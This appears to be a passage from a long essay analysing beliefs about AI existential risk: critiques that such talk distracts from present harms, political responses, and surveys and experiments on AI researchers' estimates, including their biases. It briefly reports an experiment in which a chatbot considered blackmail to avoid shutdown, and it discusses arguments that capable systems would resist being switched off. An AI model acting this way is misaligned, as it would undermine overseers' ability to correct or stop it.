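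The Frontier AI Taskforce wanted a neutral body to test AI systems, so that companies would not be "marking their own homework". The government had few people to choose from, because most of those who knew how to run such tests worked either for the companies or in the safety community. But the taskforce also recruited Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on social harms, whose hiring it announced in its second progress report alongside that of Jade Leung, a specialist in the safety of frontier systems (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). AISI reported having over 30 technical researchers after its first year. Many of its tests, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, would be worth running even if nobody believed in an AI takeover.

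### The charge of distraction

In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. Loi and colleagues give the fullest version of this complaint. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to a style of reasoning common in effective altruism, which holds that if the number of future generations is almost limitless, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people alive now, however well documented. They add that the 1% is a guess that seems more authoritative because it appears in a calculation.

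Some critics argue that the focus on extinction benefits AI companies. In their view, the companies will keep their profits if AI stays controllable, and profits won't matter if it doesn't. Meanwhile, they say, the companies can look responsible by doing safety research while avoiding accountability for harms such as the emotional manipulation of users.

Price answers that people can care about both kinds of risk, and that good regulation has to deal with both. A person can also reject the arithmetic about future generations and still worry about extinction, which would kill the eight billion people now alive. Whether extinction talk is convenient for companies depends on the policy that comes with it. For example, a ban on training larger models would cost a company a great deal, while a research grant would cost it nothing.

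Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. They argue that the idea is already affecting policy. Their best example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. It would have required safety tests and made large companies legally liable, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The bill shows that people who fear extinction can help write legislation. It also counts against the view that this fear protects companies, because it would have imposed the kind of liability that Loi and colleagues accuse companies of avoiding.

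Bareis and colleagues also say that the investor Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. This example does not work, because Andreessen has dismissed people who warn about AI as "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists", as quoted by Fisher and Severini.

### What the experiments tested

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the charge that talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms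 or benefits, or to a control group that read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

The headlines about existential risk modestly increased belief in that risk, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Participants in every group in the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

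One contrary result came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Perhaps bias in hiring looks less serious next to extinction. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The result fell just short of the threshold after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance.

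These experiments are evidence against the claim that hearing about extinction makes the public care less about other harms. They do not test whether it diverts time and money from work on those harms. A Senate committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence cannot spend it on biased hiring software, and a donor cannot give the same dollar to both causes. The experiments also cannot reproduce years of news coverage with five headlines, or show how much influence companies gain. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

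### From elites to the public

The public was relatively uninterested in extinction, which was a problem for people trying to warn about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how the subject relates to their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. Some of these researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to engage with AI safety, so they probably did not welcome the finding.

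By spring 2026, AI safety groups were paying online creators, after a decade in which donors had mostly funded work aimed at elite institutions. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley whose members had to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society. ControlAI, a British group, had received about 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator brought 1.6 million.

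Paid messages are a poor guide to what the messenger believes. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". A title's wording can also affect how many people watch a video. Drew Spartz made one about an experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down. It did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from the same research paper. It then reached 10 million views.

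In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Unlike the 2023 statement, the letter made a specific request, and the signatories' own employers would have to slow down if governments used the tools. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

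In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that his former employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had drawn about one million in its first 48 hours. Coxon's argument was not obviously new, so a better argument is unlikely to explain the difference. Lichtenberg suggests that the public had by then turned against AI for other reasons, particularly data centres. In one survey, 77% of people expected data centres to raise their electricity bills or worried that they might.

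He also suggests an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for a process in which a belief seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more of them repeat it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. But Coxon also had the public backing of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. People who had never read an argument about AI risk could reasonably take that more seriously than a view count. The 100 million views don't show how many people were persuaded, since people also look at posts they think absurd.

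### Politicians' beliefs and their policies

Politicians can restrict AI without believing that it could cause extinction. In the summer of 2026 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, moved to pause or restrict data centres. Voters' worries about electricity prices are enough to explain these moves. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute boasts of an alliance that runs from the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Its members agreed on aims such as keeping humans in charge and holding companies accountable, but, like the people who signed the 2023 statement, they did not have to agree on their reasons.

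The link between belief and policy is clearer with Senator Bernie Sanders. He had appeared in a video about the threat of superhuman AI, and in September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). It has not become law. Someone might support the bill out of concern for jobs, but few people would prioritize banning superintelligence if they thought it impossible or harmless. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" after Coxon's post, but he didn't propose a policy in that remark.

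Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, stated a version of the belief that stops short of extinction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by his office on 30 November, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control. Guterres's appeal a week earlier is harder to interpret, because someone worried only about fraud and unemployment could have made it too. According to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), he wanted a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

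David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar, thinks the warnings serve the companies that make them. He had earlier blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. In November, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, and Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that companies shape regulation to suit themselves.

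Sacks and AlgorithmWatch both accuse AI companies of profiting from fear, but they disagree about how. Loi and colleagues think talk of extinction helps companies escape accountability, while Sacks thinks it brings in rules that protect large companies from competitors. Which of them is right about a given proposal depends on which companies it would burden most. Compulsory assessments probably burden small firms more. But Amodei also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That would mainly delay the leading companies, including his own, and give their rivals time to catch up.

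## Surveys of AI researchers, 2012 to 2025

Surveys can reach people who would never sign an open letter or publish a resignation post, and can ask them for a probability. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. One question was about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that about half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, and most of the rest thought it substantial. Michie gave few other details. But the specialists who were worried can't have got their worry from the AI safety community, which did not exist for another quarter of a century.

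### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

The philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013, while Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked people to assume that such a machine would exist one day and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 answered.

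| Group | Invited | Response rate | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |

The mean for all respondents was 18%, but it depends heavily on who replied. People from the AGI conferences were a fifth of those invited and more than two-fifths of those who answered. Weighting each group by the number invited would have given a mean of about 12%, and the mean for the most-cited authors alone was 8%. None of these is the correct figure for "AI experts", because the four groups together are not a sample of any larger population.

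Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts. He suspected that researchers who did not specialise in AGI would be more cautious about how soon it would arrive. Belief in fast progress could explain part of the gap in the table, since the AGI group's median estimate was a 90% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence, compared with 50% among the most-cited authors. But it doesn't explain the answers from participants at the philosophy conference, who were often critical of claims of easy progress. They expected high-level machine intelligence at about the same time as the most-cited authors, yet rated catastrophe more than twice as likely.

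The two groups with the higher estimates had both attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. Selection, shared arguments and social transmission could each explain their higher estimates, and a single survey is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Some people refused on principle to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had given a keynote at the philosophy conference, called the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom wondered how many others had declined for the same reason, so they sent personal emails pressing 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to answer. Three replied, and their forecasts for high-level machine intelligence were not especially late. Müller and Bostrom admit that three people are too few to settle anything. The check also covered only forecast dates and left out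 views on danger. Someone as firmly opposed as Dreyfus would have ignored the second email too, so the check would have missed the strongest critics.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace co-founded and now leads, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2016, 352 responded. In 2022, it wrote to a random half of the previous year's authors at the same conferences, and 738 responded, or 17% of those contacted.

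The 2023 survey was much larger. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from a year of papers at five conferences and one journal. They found working email addresses for 18,459 people and offered each of them $50. Of these, 2,778 (15%) responded in October 2023.

Their definition of high-level machine intelligence was stricter than Müller and Bostrom's because it required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents again assumed it would exist and divided 100% probability among five outcomes, the worst now being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability of that outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

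Each respondent to the 2023 survey also answered one of three more direct questions, assigned at random. The first was about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. The third repeated the first but added "within the next 100 years". The 2024 preprint of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, lists the answers side by side.

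| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Respondents gave these answers more than three years ago, seven months after GPT-4's release. AI Impacts has since published a 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The 2023 figures are useful as a record of what researchers believed in the months after the extinction statement, but a 2026 expert panel is a better guide to current opinion.

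### What the median hides

Suppose that five researchers put the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment at 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, the same as in the second row of the table. Only one of them thinks the risk is about 5%. Two think it is close to zero, and one thinks catastrophe is more likely than not.

The real answers were similarly spread out. On that question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents gave 19% or more. On the question about five outcomes, 57.8% of respondents gave "extremely bad" at least 5%, 38% gave it at least 10%, and one in ten gave it at least 25%. Summarizing these results as "AI researchers put the risk at 5%" therefore wrongly suggests a consensus.

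In 2023, 68% of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Between 2022 and 2023, when Hinton and Bengio changed their minds, the date by which surveyed researchers as a group saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. A similar change in expected timing had alarmed Bengio, but researchers in general did not become more worried. Their mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and their mean answer to the direct question about AI causing extinction or disempowerment rose only slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

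The fall may not be real. Only 73% of respondents finished the survey in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023, so the 2022 results could overstate concern if less worried people were more likely to give up. The wider set of conferences is a less likely explanation, because respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to the rest. Whether or not the fall is real, expecting AI sooner did not by itself make most researchers more worried. Many may not have shared Bengio's view that nobody knew how to control an AI agent.

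### How wording changed the answers

People asked about the chance that losing control of AI would cause extinction or disempowerment gave a median estimate of 10%, while those asked about AI causing either outcome in any way gave 5%. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways and cannot be more probable than all of them together. A difference in means this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, and the same pattern appeared in 2022. It is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the wording of the question. Perhaps naming a cause makes a catastrophe easier to imagine.

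The question format also seems to have affected the answers. The mean was 9% when people divided 100% among five outcomes and about 16% when they estimated the chance of catastrophe directly. The five-way question assumed that machines would surpass people at every task, which should have raised the estimates, if anything, but having to leave room for four other outcomes probably lowered them. The direct question also explicitly covered disempowerment, which may have raised its estimates.

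The effects were larger for questions about timing. Some respondents gave the number of years until machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and their combined answer was 17 years. Others gave the probability that machines would do so within 10, 20 or 40 years, and their answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years. When AI Impacts asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, the date moved from 2047 to 2116. A job is more or less a set of tasks, so a gap of about 70 years is hard to justify.

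Other surveys have worded the question differently. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from NeurIPS and ICML and found a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) mentions this result beside its own 5% and describes the two questions as similar. Grace and colleagues summarise a 2022 survey of computational linguists in which 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Because "plausibly" has no agreed threshold, a person who puts the chance at 2% could honestly agree or disagree.

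The largest framing effect comes from an experiment by Karger and colleagues on college graduates. Participants gave probabilities of extinction from AI nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". If AI researchers are as easily swayed, those who answer "5%" may just mean that the probability is small.

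AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of its methods, responds to the suggestion that people who answered 5% secretly held tiny probabilities. It argues that someone who meant 0.0001% would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5, and that it would be odd if only the 5% answers were mistakes when so many people gave 10%, 20% or more. These are good replies, but they are less help with respondents who had no definite probability in mind until they were asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, points out that AI experts also have no track record in forecasting AGI.

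Respondents estimated the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, but news reports often mention only extinction. AI Impacts acknowledges that it doesn't know how much of the 5% estimate is for extinction itself. Some respondents described other disasters in their written comments.

### Who answers

The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%, so about 15,700 researchers with working email addresses did not take part. If their opinions differ from the respondents', the result suffers from non-response bias.

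In a hypothetical group of 1,000 researchers, 300 are concerned about AI existential risk. Concerned researchers are twice as likely to answer a survey (23% compared with 11.5%), so it receives about 69 answers from them and 81 from the rest. The overall response rate is 15%, as in 2023, but 46% of respondents are concerned, compared with 30% of the whole group. The answers alone would not reveal this error. A larger survey with the same response rates would give a more precise estimate but would not correct the error.

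The bias can also go the other way. If researchers concerned about AI risk avoided a survey because they thought that studying AI progress would speed it up, the survey would undercount them.

At a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard, organisers asked the audience a version of the first direct question. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the median for AI researchers. The organisers had added a few words to the question and asked it more than two years later, but much of the difference probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event.

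### What AI Impacts' defence rules out

Grace and her colleagues tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they took part. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk. It also included the organisers' names and affiliations and links to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have guessed more about the survey. In 2022 Grace had sent invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford and MIRI, and noticed no systematic difference in response rates, though she calls this an informal test.

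In the 2023 survey, 95% of respondents who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Even if everyone who left early or skipped the extinction questions had been among the least worried, the median answers to those questions would still be 5%. The 2022 results are much harder to defend this way, because more than a quarter of respondents did not finish.

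Some critics suspect that AI safety enthusiasts were overrepresented in the survey, and AI Impacts agrees that they are probably more likely to respond. But only 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little" are unlikely to have joined the survey to campaign about it, and their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%.

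Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both major donors to AI safety, funded the survey. Grace replies that such work is easy to fund, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. That seems fair, and the organisers made the data public, so sceptics can check it for bias.

These checks rule out the claims that a small group of activists produced the 5% median or that sceptics quit the survey halfway through, but a milder bias could remain in which ordinary researchers chose to respond. Someone who regards talk of AI's long-term future as a waste of time, as Dreyfus did, may delete an email about "the future of AI progress" even if it doesn't mention extinction. The respondents who had thought little about the subject still chose to take part, so their answers cannot show what equally uninterested non-respondents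 believe.

In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Non-response bias could easily have made a large minority look like a majority. If the true share among all researchers were exactly half, those who held this view would have needed to respond only about 1.4 times as often as everyone else, or roughly 17% of them against 13% of the rest. Differences of that size are ordinary. When Grace and colleagues looked up the public details of 589 people who had not responded, they found that researchers in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. For the true share to be 10%, however, researchers who held this view would have needed to respond 12 times as often, so non-response bias is unlikely to explain the result if very few researchers were concerned.

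The defence also limits the result's value as evidence of danger. The more AI Impacts relies on people who have hardly thought about the subject, the less likely it is that their 5% reflects a judgement about the argument. They may have picked up the idea from the news or been unwilling to rule it out. People who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher estimates, but they may have thought about it more because they were already worried.

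### The University College London survey

Researchers at University College London asked an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" More than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries took part, and the team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4% of the answers named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). More people named hype about AI than named existential risk.

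Other headings cover related worries, with 4.0% of answers mentioning alignment and control, 2.0% the development of advanced AI, and 1.0% human disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these make up at most about 10% of answers, because the team could count one answer under several headings. Karanam did most of the sorting herself, and acknowledges that sorting thousands of short answers takes judgement.

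AI Impacts criticises a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which from its size appears to be the same one, for its 4% response rate and for not reporting efforts to measure non-response bias. With so few replies, a small difference in who chose to answer could change the percentages substantially. But nobody has shown in which direction, and only an enormous bias could make a worry that most researchers put first show up as one that 3.4% mentioned.

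The two surveys are compatible because one measured probability and the other measured researchers' top worries. A majority in the AI Impacts survey gave disaster at least a 5% chance, while hardly anyone in the UCL survey mentioned it. Suppose a researcher, Mei, thinks there is a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction and a 95% chance that it makes misinformation much worse. Asked what worries her most, she names misinformation, because it is already happening and she expects more of it. If every researcher were like Mei, AI Impacts would find a median of 5% and UCL would find that nobody named existential risk.

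Conversely, someone who puts extinction at 0.5% may name it first because it would be so much worse than anything else. Answers to an open question also depend on what comes to mind, so they leave out risks that people take seriously but don't dwell on. AI Impacts instead asked people for the probability of extinction, which can produce a figure from someone who has never worried about the subject.

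The two surveys mostly agree where they overlap. When AI Impacts asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, false information ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. In another question, 55% said people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers evidently thought the public worried for bad reasons, but would not put the chance of disaster at zero.

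Karanam's title continues "Our survey suggests not", which goes further than her data allow. Extinction was not foremost in most researchers' minds, but they may still have thought it possible. People who quote AI Impacts make the opposite mistake if they treat a 5% estimate as a sign of alarm. In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. When AI Impacts described the problem that an advanced system might do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. But respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

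Academic and industry researchers gave similar answers in both surveys. In the AI Impacts survey the median was 5% for each group, and in the UCL survey about the same share of each group named existential risk. Industry researchers should be more worried than academics if companies spread the fear among their staff as publicity, and less worried if people who fear AI refuse to help build it. Neither pattern appears, although the two effects could cancel out, and a worried researcher may choose a company's safety team over a university.

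## Do researchers who know the arguments worry more?

If people come to fear AI because the arguments are good, those who know the arguments should worry more than those who don't, and hearing them should change minds. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median 9% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little. But on the question about five outcomes, both groups gave "extremely bad" a median of 5%. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, which reanalyzed the data from the 2022 survey, also found more concern among those who had thought more about the subject.

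### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about knowledge more directly. About 10% of the 1,090 people who received the survey by email responded, most of the recipients having published at NeurIPS. Non-response bias is therefore at least as much of a worry as in the larger surveys. The 111 participants rated their familiarity with four AI safety terms and four machine learning terms, and rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale.

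People who expected future AI systems to be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that others overstate catastrophic risks and that we can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly. People who expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field calls these two clusters of belief "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". They differ on whether very capable systems will have lasting goals of their own, which is the crux of the core argument. LeCun's comparison of AI to jets fits the tool cluster, and Bengio's comparison of AI to a new species fits the agent cluster.

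Field found the clusters by looking for correlations between statements. The correlations show which beliefs go together, but not that experts form two camps, because the same correlations could appear if most experts held views somewhere between the two.

In the survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Since 77 and 43 add up to 120, at least a fifth of respondents must have held both of the first two views. These views are compatible, just as an engineer can want colleagues to take fire safety seriously and still think newspapers exaggerate the danger of fire. The 77% figure therefore seems to reflect a sense of professional responsibility more than alarm.

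### Why familiarity might go with concern

Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" it. The actual share is higher, because another 16% knew a little about it and some of the other 63% had heard the term without knowing what it meant.

People who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. With 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to −0.40. A similar pattern appeared for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people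 who knew that term at least fairly well, 15% thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. If so, learning about the research makes people worry more. But people who already fear AI may also read more about it because they are worried, or membership of the AI safety community may cause both the knowledge and the worry. A student who joins a reading group can pick up the term "instrumental convergence" and her friends' worries in the same month, even if neither leads to the other.

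Membership matters especially here because most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey and where Field was a fellow. Field reports that safety researchers made up only 9.3% of respondents. The percentages for the four career groups fit a total of 86 people, which would make eight safety researchers. Their average answers to the nine statements are all multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements.

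Even so small a group can produce a correlation if it differs enough from everyone else. The correlation it produces by itself is

p × (1 − p) × a × b

where p is the group's share of the sample, and a and b are the gaps between the group and everyone else on the two questions, in standard deviations. The safety researchers averaged 1.57 out of 5 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, about 1.4 standard deviations below the rest. If they were also 2 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, which is a guess, the result is 0.08 × 0.92 × 1.4 × 2, or about 0.21. Seven or eight people, most of them from one fellowship, could therefore account for nearly all of the correlation, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else. Leaving them out and calculating it again would show whether they do.

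Researchers can also know an argument without knowing its name. About half of the respondents (51%) expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, although 63% barely knew the term for the argument that predicts this. At least 14% must therefore have accepted part of the argument while barely knowing the term. Experts often don't know terms from neighbouring specialisms. In the same survey, 41% barely knew what Markov random fields were, a standard topic in machine learning.

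### Randomised reading tests

An experiment can separate these explanations because chance determines who reads an argument. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts, then asked again for their views on the nine statements. Three of the texts were an excerpt from Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, a warning about new technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI that did not mention AGI or extinction.

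Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance, and the texts did not differ significantly in their effects. Participants liked Russell's excerpt best. One participant dismissed the assigned text as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Field takes the small shifts as a sign that experts have robust worldviews and may be defensive about them.

The test was too small to show that. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. The answers to the statement about overstated risks had a standard deviation of 1.19 points. Assuming a correlation of 0.8 between people's answers before and after reading, which makes changes easier to detect, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two texts of about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. That is a large effect to expect from a text that takes less than five minutes to read. The headlines in Hoes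 and Gilardi's experiments raised belief in existential risk by about 0.25 points. Field's test would have had only about a one in five chance of detecting an effect of that size, and would have needed about 140 readers per text to raise that chance to 80%. The result therefore rules out very large changes in opinion, but not modest ones.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a larger but informal test on the American public. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated the chance again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

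In an earlier round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them, even though many said they found the argument fairly compelling. This suggests that whether people raise or lower their estimates depends heavily on whether they also see counterarguments. Most essays about AI risk, for or against, give less space to the other side's replies than to their own case.

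One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, presented as an explanation of how AI might threaten humanity but containing only the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the three least effective at raising participants' estimates, yet they rated it the third most compelling. AI Impacts saw this as a discouraging sign about the public's ability to tell a real argument from an irrelevant one.

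The argument that experts take the risk seriously was the least effective, though it should have done well if people simply adopted the beliefs of authorities. One possible reason is that it included the experts' estimate of about a 5% chance of extinction. The participants' average estimate was already 24%, so some may have lowered theirs to match the experts'.

### Vael Gates's interviews

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, gave researchers much more time to respond to the arguments. In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. All but five came from lists of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. The invitations did not mention AI safety, but Gates says the response rate was very low and biased the sample towards friendly people.

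Gates put two arguments to them: that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. For each argument, 55 people said at some point that it was valid. Those who rejected the argument about shutdown mostly said that designers would not give a system such an objective, or that people or other AI systems would supervise it. People objected to the argument about designers' intentions by saying that engineers would test systems before releasing them, that normal AI development would solve the problem, or that humans have alignment problems too. Seventeen people were more worried about misuse. Field later drew on 42 of these interviews to write the nine statements, which helps explain why the survey's "tool" beliefs resemble the objections Gates heard.

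About 30 researchers who had never heard of AI alignment accepted the argument about designers' intentions. They made up a little over half of those new to the term, while a little over 60% of those who knew the term accepted the argument. These 30 are some of the best evidence for shared arguments, because they accepted a central premise on first hearing it and had little obvious connection with the AI safety community. But they were talking to someone who was clearly interested in the argument, and some may have called it valid out of politeness. Gates's team also counted anyone who ever called the argument valid, including people who rejected it at another point in the conversation.

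In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates reports that people who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were weakly but fairly consistently more sympathetic to the arguments. The same was true of researchers at higher-ranked universities and those with a higher h-index, a measure of how much their work is cited. This is the opposite of what we would expect if only poorly informed or marginal researchers accepted the arguments. But Gates made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some of these results may be due to chance.

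Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. Those who had said during the interview that they had changed their minds were much more likely to report a lasting effect (a correlation of 0.49), so they were not just being polite at the time.

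But Gates did not ask what the lasting effect was. Researchers who had rejected the argument about designers' intentions were more likely to report a lasting effect than those who had accepted it. Some may have become more concerned, while others may have become surer of their objections or found the subject interesting. An hour of conversation clearly got researchers to think about AI risk, but these figures don't show how many of them became more worried.

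### The Harvard event

The organisers of the Harvard event, whose audience was much more worried than AI researchers, did measure whether attendees became more or less worried. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports that about 180 people attended and 89 completed surveys both before and after.

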